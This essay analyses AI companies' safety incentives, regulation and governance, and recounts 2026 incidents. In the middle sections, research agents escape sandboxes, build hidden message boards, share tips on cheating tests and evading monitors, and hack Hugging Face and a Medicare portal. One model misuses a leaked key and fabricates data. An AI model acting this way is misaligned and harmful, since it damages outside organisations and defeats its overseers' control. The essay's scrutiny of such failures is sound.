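The threat of resignations lowers the net cost of safety. It does not change s, the share of the harm a company bears, because researchers who won't work for a careless company leave whether or not an accident happens. If skipping the $50 million measure would cost the company $30 million in departures and replacement hiring, the measure's net cost is $20 million, and a company that bears 20% of the harm breaks even. Customers who ask to see test results before they buy have the same effect.

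Employees and customers can only reward the safety work they see, which weakens this kind of pressure. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company could design evaluations that look rigorous but are fairly easy to pass. They also expect a good safety reputation to attract staff and customers, but did not measure how much that reputation was worth.

### Liability and its ceiling

Making the company pay for the harm is the most direct way to raise s. The L.A. Times column quotes Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that AI companies' practices are already subject to product liability and to tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm. It also cites Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, who says that investigators should not drop a case because a company did not intend the harm. So s is above zero even without new legislation. It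 is probably well below 1, because victims have to prove what caused their loss, which is difficult when the harm came through a criminal or another company's software rather than directly from the model.

Even a perfect court can't collect more than a company has, so if the company's assets are worth A, s can't exceed A/H. The table covers a company worth $50 billion that is legally liable for all the harm it causes, and a measure that cuts the chance of that harm by one percentage point.

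| Size of the harm | What the measure saves society | What it saves the company | Highest possible s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $500 million | 50% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $500 million | 5% |

Harm beyond $50 billion adds nothing to the company's incentive. The company would refuse to pay $600 million for the measure in the last row, even though the measure would save society $10 billion. Very large companies have more to lose, but much of their value is expected future profit, which would shrink in the same disaster that led to the claims. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit on how much can be paid in claims and make companies pay for risk in advance, though insurers can run out of money too. Liability is therefore weakest against the catastrophes that worry AI safety researchers most.

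The effect of a safety rule also depends on which company has to follow it. Many AI products start as a general model built by one company, which another company then adapts for a specific use, such as in hospitals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models minimum safety standards in this arrangement and finds that a weak standard imposed only on the company adapting the model can make the finished product less safe.

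A simple example with made-up numbers shows how. Each point of safety in the finished product brings in $4, which the two companies split equally, and adding n points costs a company n² dollars. With no rule, each company adds one point, so the product reaches 2 and each earns $3. Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.9 points. The developer can then add nothing, because the specialist has to supply all 1.9 points itself and still makes a profit of 19 cents. The developer's profit rises to $3.80, and safety falls from 2 to 1.9.

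If the regulator instead requires a safety level of 1.2 from the developer and 2.4 in the finished product, safety rises to 2.4 and each company earns $3.36. Both earn more than they would with no rule, because each can rely on the other's contribution. The model doesn't include outside victims or use any data, so it can't show how often rules backfire in practice. Still, its result is a reason to be wary of laws that put all the duties on hospitals and other deployers.

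### Rivals who do not wait

Higher liability may not be enough if safety work causes delay. Suppose the $50 million measure also delays a release by a month, during which a rival wins customers worth $60 million in profit. The measure now costs the company $110 million, but would save it only $100 million even if it were liable for all the harm, so the company would not adopt it. Most of the $60 million is not lost to society, because the rival earns it. If a rule made both companies wait the same month, the company would not lose that profit to its rival.

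Competition led Anthropic to change one of its safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, ties safeguards to how capable its models are and originally included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were not adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

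Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. In the model, this argument concerns the probability of harm, p(x), as well as lost sales. If a rival will soon release an equally dangerous model, one company's pause does little to reduce that probability.

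That may be true, but a company that only wanted to protect its market share would give the same reason. Dario Amodei's calls since then for binding regulation and an industry-wide slowdown are some evidence for the stated reason, though they would also suit a company that feared being overtaken. Whatever the motive, the revised policy releases Anthropic from pausing when its rivals are close behind, which is when it would lose the most by pausing. Some restraint is still possible under competition, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work later in 2026.

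The founders' beliefs are the other reason to expect restraint. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive for founding Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. Sincere concern has the same effect as a higher s. If a founder treats each dollar of harm to strangers as 37.5 cents of harm to the company, the effective share rises from 20% to 50% (0.2 + 0.375 × 0.8), which is just enough to justify the original measure. Such concern also covers harm to people who can't sue, boycott or resign.

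This protection lasts only as long as people with those beliefs control the decision, although trusts and board committees can shield them from investors to some extent. Delaney and colleagues left values out of their analysis of incentives, partly because they expected companies to become more driven by profit as the sums involved grew. Sincere belief can also favour speed, because a founder who is convinced that rivals are more reckless will see delay as a danger to the public and so have both moral and commercial reasons to release.

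Executives would die too in a catastrophe that killed everyone, so they have a personal reason to be careful that no court could give them. But an executive who thinks rivals will build the same dangerous system anyway has no reason to believe that stopping would save lives.

### What companies choose to study

If incentives affect safety work, they should be visible in the topics that companies research. Delaney and colleagues searched the companies' websites and a large archive of research papers for work on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They assigned each of the 80 papers they collected to the topic that fitted it best, and assessed how each topic might help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and its products.

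| Topic | Papers | Commercial incentive, as Delaney and colleagues judged it |
|---|---|---|
| Training models with human feedback | 31 | Strong, because it makes products more helpful |
| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | 19 | Indirect, through better understanding of models and easier hiring |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Strong, because it opens up high-stakes markets |
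| Safety evaluations | 9 | Moderate, because governments increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking, honesty, safety by design, and removing dangerous knowledge | 10 | Varied |
| Building small models that misbehave, in order to study them | 1 | Weak, with some legal and reputational risk |
| Interactions between AI systems | 0 | Weak, because blame is hard to assign |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0 | Limited, since it mainly widens where models can be deployed |

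The most popular topic was the one with the clearest commercial benefit, but popularity matched commercial benefit only loosely. Interpretability came second, though its commercial benefit was only indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, which led Delaney and colleagues to suggest that the company's values and history might explain them. Anthropic researchers had also pioneered the study of deliberately misbehaving models, even though this seemed to be against the company's interest.

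A company that has documented how its models could deceive people may be easier to sue for negligence if a model later does so. Raising s can therefore discourage a company from finding out how large p(x) is, unless the law also protects or requires the research.

The mapping excluded work that the companies kept private, and its search missed some DeepMind research on how AI systems interact. The same team counted the papers and judged the incentives, so the match between the counts and the incentives is not an independent test. The mapping also covers only 2022 to 2024, when the models were much weaker.

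Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a larger sample and a broader definition of safety that included the effects of products already in use. They identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to sort the papers by topic and separately searched titles and abstracts for words linked to risks in use, such as medical settings, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. These words appeared in only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers.

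But the figure for the universities was 6%. University researchers have no product to protect, so commercial incentives can't explain most of the neglect. They do lack data on how people use AI products, which the companies hold and rarely share. Strauss and colleagues also blame a preoccupation with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), which they believe spread from the companies to the universities. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than universities did (16% against 12%), which suggests they don't neglect the subject altogether.

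The breakdown by type of risk fits the externality model better than the totals do. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted 24 company papers and 28 university papers on accuracy, a problem that paying customers notice. On misinformation, which mostly harms other people, they counted 8 from companies and 53 from universities. Relative to their total output, companies wrote about twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. The counts are small and depend on keywords, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

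A newer study, *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), covers papers by all authors, not only companies. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 whose main subject was safety. Only 11% of these mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics, and 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. The gap in mentions of harm is partly due to Silva classing work on discrimination, privacy and similar harms as ethics. Those definitions do not explain the reliance on automated metrics, which is consistent with the safety engineers' complaint that the field tests models more than the systems around them.

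### Lobbying and regulatory capture

A company can also protect its profits by influencing the laws that determine s. In the original example, the company does not buy the measure and expects to pay $40 million (0.2 × 0.02 × $10 billion). If a new liability law raised its share to 60%, it would buy the measure, and its total expected cost would rise to $110 million. Stopping the law would be worth up to $70 million to the company, even though the law would benefit society.

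AI companies lobby more than they used to. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the amounts declared for July to September 2026 as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline is an estimate by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which put the rise over a year earlier at 61%. The companies used different accounting methods, so neither the total nor the comparison between companies is exact.

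These are modest sums for such large companies. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that readers can't tell from the declarations which side a company took on a bill or whether it got its way. For instance, OpenAI lobbied on antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors, which could help companies coordinate on safety or avoid competing. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry. Of these two aims, only deterring regulation would keep s low.

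Election spending is much larger and its purpose is clearer. By late 2025 Leading the Future, a political fund that generally opposes AI regulation, had raised over $100 million from donors including OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025) describes the fund's multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose major incidents. The act became law anyway and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The campaign is strong evidence of the donors' aims, but it provides little evidence that they can achieve them.

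Capture is harder to demonstrate than lobbying because it requires evidence that officials changed course in the industry's favour. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 news stories published around four international AI events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that matched known patterns of corporate capture, according to Holyrood's *AI companies adopting playbook of 'Big Tobacco and Big Pharma'*. The study shows that AI companies use methods familiar from the tobacco and oil industries. However, journalists tend to report visible conflict, and a count of attempts at influence does not show how many succeeded.

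Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They examined 2,664 written comments on 40 federal rule proposals and requests for information about AI, using a language model to extract the evidence each one cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

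Tran and colleagues' result does not rule out that the companies have influence by other means. The study covers public submissions, so it would miss private meetings, and it did not examine whether the comments changed any rule. Tran and colleagues also cite earlier research on federal rulemaking in general, which found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces a state bill that would have made developers describe their training data. After objections from lobbyists and other organisations, legislators reduced the required "description" to "a high-level summary", added exemptions and limited the bill to generative AI. The final text had no provisions to enforce the disclosures. One case isn't enough to establish how often pressure weakens bills in this way, and some of the objections may have been sound. For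 example, opponents wanted the duties to apply only to high-risk AI, which is a reasonable position.

Industry can also influence the experts legislators consult. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent AI policy paper did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI firms that regulation might affect. Readers needed to know about these ties to judge the paper's advice, though the ties do not make the advice wrong.

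Some opponents of regulation use the risk of capture as an argument against regulating AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect the preferences of concentrated industries, which have more money and more reason to lobby than the public, and that hasty AI laws may therefore expose people to a subtler danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument against a central AI regulator. The risk is real, since a captured agency could write rules that shut out smaller competitors and do little for safety. But s would also stay low without a regulator, so the argument is a stronger case for protecting an agency from the industry than for letting the companies govern themselves.

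## What is the case for company leadership, and what does the companies' record show?

One argument for letting AI companies lead is that nobody else can do the work, even if the companies have too little incentive to protect outsiders. They have the unreleased models, the computing power, most of the specialists and much unwritten knowledge. They can also act quickly, and they alone can switch their systems off. In 2026 a series of breaches by the companies' own AI agents tested each of these claims.

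### Why developers might carry the first duty

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, asked how a government should regulate the most capable models when it doesn't yet know which safety measures work. It could write rules, which tell a developer exactly what to do, such as testing for dangerous abilities by a set protocol. Or it could state a principle, such as requiring the developer to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and let the developer work out how. Rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage companies to meet the letter of the requirements without considering their purpose. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles and adding rules as knowledge improves.

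The argument for company leadership is mainly that companies know more about AI safety than regulators do. AI companies employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay them more than other research institutions can and give them unrestricted access to models. Regulators have limited expertise and see little of what happens inside the companies, so their detailed rules might well require the wrong measures. It is much easier for regulators to judge whether a company's safety case is good enough than to specify good practice in advance, and they can ask outside experts to help judge it.

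Schuett and colleagues would not leave the companies alone, since they assume that market pressure will lead developers to spend too little on safety. They want regulators to have the power to investigate developers and correct bad practice, and they suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. They also warn that the industry may capture a regulator that learns from it, and say that governments urgently need experts of their own. They would accept heavier use of rules if researchers outside the companies could develop safety measures equally well. Mike Johnson's case for letting the companies lead relies on the claim that developers are best placed to develop these measures, but omits the oversight that Schuett and colleagues call for.

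Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, argues that AI companies should not lead on questions that affect all of society. *Asking Big Tech to police AI* (Pringle, 2024) reports that he compared them to oil companies, which he said are not responsible for solving climate change. In his view, governments should stop oil companies from causing it or make them pay for the damage. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because scientists outside the oil industry can measure carbon dioxide, while nobody outside an AI company can examine an unreleased model without the company's help.

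### The Hugging Face breach

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Many of the training environments gave the models' agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. The agents found ways to get online and to contact each other anyway, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, one agent left a note for others in a shared software store, and the store gradually became a message board.

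An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the board to move through the network. On-call staff decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to wipe the board. The company then resumed its cybersecurity tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new board.

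The test required the agents to exploit weaknesses in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may have had no solution. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for answers elsewhere, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers. One agent described this in its recorded reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Many of the agents already had an answer that the test would accept, so the break-in did not raise their scores, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI would also check how they had found that answer.

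Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the agents and published an account on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and made its involvement public on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials its agents had used and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

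### Access, staff and unwritten knowledge

The investigation that followed supports the claim about access. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that nobody outside OpenAI could have studied beforehand. The company's researchers went back through the model's training records and found that, during a training run that contributed to it, agents had increasingly probed their surroundings for ways to cheat and sent each other unauthorised messages. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating, so a better-sealed test environment would have dealt with only part of the problem.

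The search for other incidents is too large for most outside groups to run. It covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs over $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

But people can use a company's access without working for it. OpenAI let in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another independent group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they had only a few days on site and that their organisations published a 91-page analysis. They needed OpenAI's permission, but a law could require a company to admit outside researchers. Access is therefore a good reason to do the work inside the companies, but a much weaker reason to let their executives direct it.

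Hugging Face did the most urgent part of the work using only its own logs. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the material because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety filters. The episode does suggest that companies designing safeguards should consult the people who will have to defend themselves in an emergency.

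OpenAI had many people who understood models, but their expertise did not prevent the breach. Containment, monitoring and the system for passing on warnings failed in June and July, and these are the concerns of safety engineers. A safety engineer would have asked in advance which alerts should stop a test automatically, so that the decision did not depend on whoever was on call.

Unwritten knowledge was a poor safeguard at OpenAI. In late May, one team knew that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with the crash on 5 July either did not know about the board or did not understand what it meant, and they allowed the tests to resume. Engineers may well know more about their systems than any document contains, but that only helps if the right colleague hears about it in time. If much of the important knowledge is unwritten, the companies should write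 more of it down.

### Speed and the power to stop a system

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it went from an alert to a public statement in two days, and it deactivated and encrypted the prototype, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July. No legislature works at that pace. But the company had also moved fast in early July, when it restarted the tests within days without understanding why the store had failed.

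The part of the case that is hardest to dispute is that companies have the power to stop their systems. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its servers, but only OpenAI could switch them off. OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until 22 days after the alert of 27 June. In the last of those days, the agents gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool.

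Both OpenAI and Anthropic later stopped work on a larger scale:

- **OpenAI, August.** It announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*.
- **Anthropic, August.** It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.
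- **OpenAI, September.** An agent in training got past an internet filter on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Soon afterwards it shelved the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

These pauses are evidence that companies can show restraint despite competition. They are weaker evidence that companies will stop before harm occurs, because the August pauses came after agents had broken into other organisations. However, OpenAI also cited the growing capabilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as a reason for stronger safeguards.

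The companies also chose when to start again. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, although its own evaluations had found that the model's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before. Later that month its head of alignment research, Kai Chen, said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A company that says this and keeps training models is deciding for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.

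### Who told the people affected, and when

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious of several. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. It retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of earlier runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

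The agency's staff saw the email almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email was sent. The government was slow too, but by then OpenAI had known about the breach for about a month.

Other agents took over a little-used German programming wiki for about two months and used it to exchange advice on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). Researchers counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a way for the others to continue.

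Anthropic's models also broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest breach was in April, and the company disclosed all three on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened.

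| Incident in 2026 | Who noticed it and who disclosed it | How long those affected waited |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face noticed it and disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI disclosed its own role on 21 July | Nine or ten days to learn whose agents they were |
| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI noticed it by 12 August and told the agency on 10 September; the prime minister told the public in late September | 83 days, including at least 29 after OpenAI had recorded the breach |
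| German wiki, about two months | Moderators were deleting pages in June; Reuters disclosed OpenAI's role by 7 September | Two to three months from the first deletions to OpenAI's confirmation |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July | Up to four months, unless Anthropic told them privately first |

### Competence and candour

Competence here means preventing, noticing and stopping harmful behaviour, and candour means telling the people affected and the public about it. A company can have one without the other. In July OpenAI was slow to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face but quick to admit it. In the Medicare case, it ran a large search and found a breach that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, as its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at an Australian parliamentary hearing in October. However, after finding the breach,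 OpenAI waited four weeks to tell the agency.

Kwon apologised for the delay. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, but had learned that it is better to inform people even with partial information. The explanation is plausible, since a false alarm to a foreign government would be embarrassing. But Hugging Face had published its own account within days, while still working out whether the intruder had reached customer data.

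The evidence on candour is worse in the other cases. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured them, but the accusation was about executives. Anonymous accounts deserve some caution. OpenAI was also right that the industry had no common standard for disclosing such incidents, and no US law required it to report this one.

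Congress also had trouble getting answers. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote to OpenAI on 10 August to ask about the July incidents and request the agents' logs. The company replied on 31 August without the logs, and Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the response "insufficient" in a second letter. His colleague Pat Ryan said the two had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases and that it had refused to answer. By 31 August, OpenAI's security team had known about the Medicare breach for at least 19 days. The people who drafted the reply may not have been told, which would make this a second case of important knowledge not reaching the people who needed it.

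OpenAI deserves credit for some damaging admissions. Its first statement, on 21 July, described the test environment as "highly isolated" and mentioned no earlier warnings. In its August technical report, OpenAI disclosed both the sightings in May and the alert of 27 June, and conceded that early signals could have led to a faster response. However, it had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review did not cover the weeks in which staff missed those warnings. For that period, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own account.

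### OpenAI's rules for disclosure

On 16 September OpenAI set out a voluntary reporting procedure in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports on earlier cases. In one case, a user asked a model for earnings figures for a California county. The model found an exposed access key online and used it without permission. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up and presented them as data from the source the user wanted.

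Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI discovered the California case on 25 May and the most recent one on 9 August. The public learned of them 114 and 38 days later, respectively. OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now flag a case, but the company's own safety and alignment staff still decide whether to publish it.

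OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12 (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Complex cases, including incidents that involve outsiders, have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face breach would have counted as complex (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). The targets therefore apply to the cases where delay is least likely to hurt anyone. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). That promise matters more to a hospital or a government agency than a published report does, but it is also voluntary.

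The argument for leaving the details to developers is weakest for disclosure. Regulators may lack the knowledge to decide how to train a safer model, but they don't need it to require developers to tell a website's owner that an agent broke into the site. Even Schuett and colleagues think that governments can already specify what information developers should report. The European Union requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two. OpenAI sent the European Commission a report about the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it arrived. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome compulsory reporting.

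### Why incident counts cannot rank the companies

By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised access to the country's government systems and found none. It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic's models behave better, but these figures can't support that. The number of incidents a company publishes depends on three things:

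published incidents = actual incidents × share the company detects × share of those it publishes

Suppose one company has 100 incidents, detects 60% of them and publishes all of those. A second has 300 incidents, detects 20% and publishes half of those. The first publishes 60 reports and the second 30, so the second looks twice as safe even though it had three times as many incidents.

These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects the real ones. OpenAI is spending heavily to search its records back to November 2025, which will add to its total. It has warned that its six reports do not show how often its models misbehave. Even a complete count would need adjusting, because companies differ in how many agents they run and how much freedom they give them. The delays in the table are slightly more informative because they measure the companies' conduct after an incident, but they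 also cover only incidents that came to light. A fair ranking would require an outsider to search every company's logs in the same way.

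## What power should safety staff and boards have inside a company?

When a monitoring tool raised the alert of 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue. A safety department helps at such a moment only if someone in it can overrule colleagues who want to carry on, and can expect to keep the job afterwards. A title such as "head of safety" tells an outsider little about that. Four other facts matter more:

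- **Reporting line.** A safety chief who reports to the head of product has to persuade the person whose launch is at stake, and bad news may go no further.
- **Dismissal.** If the chief executive can dismiss the safety chief at will, the safety chief has a reason to save objections for the worst cases.
- **Stop authority.** Without it, the safety chief can only advise.
- **Budget.** If the product side controls the money and computing time, it can avoid an awkward finding by not paying for the test.

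The four work together. For instance, a committee with full authority to stop a model but no staff has to judge that model on evidence its developers prepared.

### NASA's safety office

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

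NASA had a safety organisation when the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003. After the Challenger disaster of 1986, a presidential commission had criticised a "silent safety" system that lacked staff, money, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a much stronger system, but found a safety culture "straining to hold together the vestiges of a once robust systems safety program". The journalist Graham Warwick reported that NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, and that safety had lost out to cost and schedule.

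The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) recommended that NASA separate technical decisions from the launch programme. It called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. The authority would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver, which is permission to fly although the craft does not meet a requirement. Board member Stephen Turcotte told reporters that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The board's summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, also called for a safety organisation with line authority, meaning the power to direct safety work at every level.

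Waivers matter because NASA had come to treat foam strikes as normal after earlier crews came home safely, even though the shuttle's requirements did not allow them. It had treated the defect that destroyed Challenger in much the same way. Unlike an engineer with no launch date to meet, a manager with one has a reason to grant another exception.

A safety authority that gains nothing from a launch may refuse too often, and AI companies would object that their rivals will not wait. These are reasons to let somebody argue for the launch, but not to let that person make the safety decision too. A company could let its chief executive overrule the safety chief only in writing, with a copy to the board. A harder problem is that an AI company's safety authority would have to write many of its requirements before it could enforce them, whereas NASA already had detailed ones.

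### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee began in May 2024 as an advisory body with Sam Altman among its members, according to OpenAI (2024). That September the company replaced it with an independent committee of the board, which had the authority to delay a release. OpenAI named four members, none of them executives of the company:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
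- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general
- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

The committee's present powers date from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public mission alongside profit. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls this corporation. Under the terms in Delaware News (2025), the committee can demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend the corporation's board meetings and see the information its directors receive about safety decisions.

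The committee has used its authority. In May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay, and that its requests for more data had held up other models. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports his testimony in an audit by lawyers at two advocacy groups that regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. The lawyers found the testimony encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the committee acted.

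The same audit found weaknesses in the committee's independence and resources. In September 2026, Altman and every other nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The two directors it added in July had joined both boards, and each ran a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The committee's members work part-time, and the lawyers found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The committee therefore depends heavily on briefings from the managers it oversees.

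The committee's power before a release is also unclear. It oversees development too, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines what the committee can veto. A veto over releases would not have stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and the public does not know whether anyone told the committee about the warnings that preceded the breach.

Below the committee, a Safety Advisory Group drawn from several departments assesses risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to the company's leaders, according to OpenAI (2025). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, is an employee, and the restructuring agreements, as Not For Private Gain lists them, do not protect anyone in that job from dismissal, although they do protect the committee's role.

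### Anthropic's trust and its scaling officer

Anthropic relies mainly on control over board appointments. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the seven directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its November public offering. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves and can only replace the directors who could. Replacing directors would be a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week.

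The Trust may also have quicker powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions, under undisclosed terms. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic must also warn the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

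The Trust cannot secure its board majority alone. It elects three directors directly and nominates a fourth, but the fourth needs the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. Reuters reported in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. The seven founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

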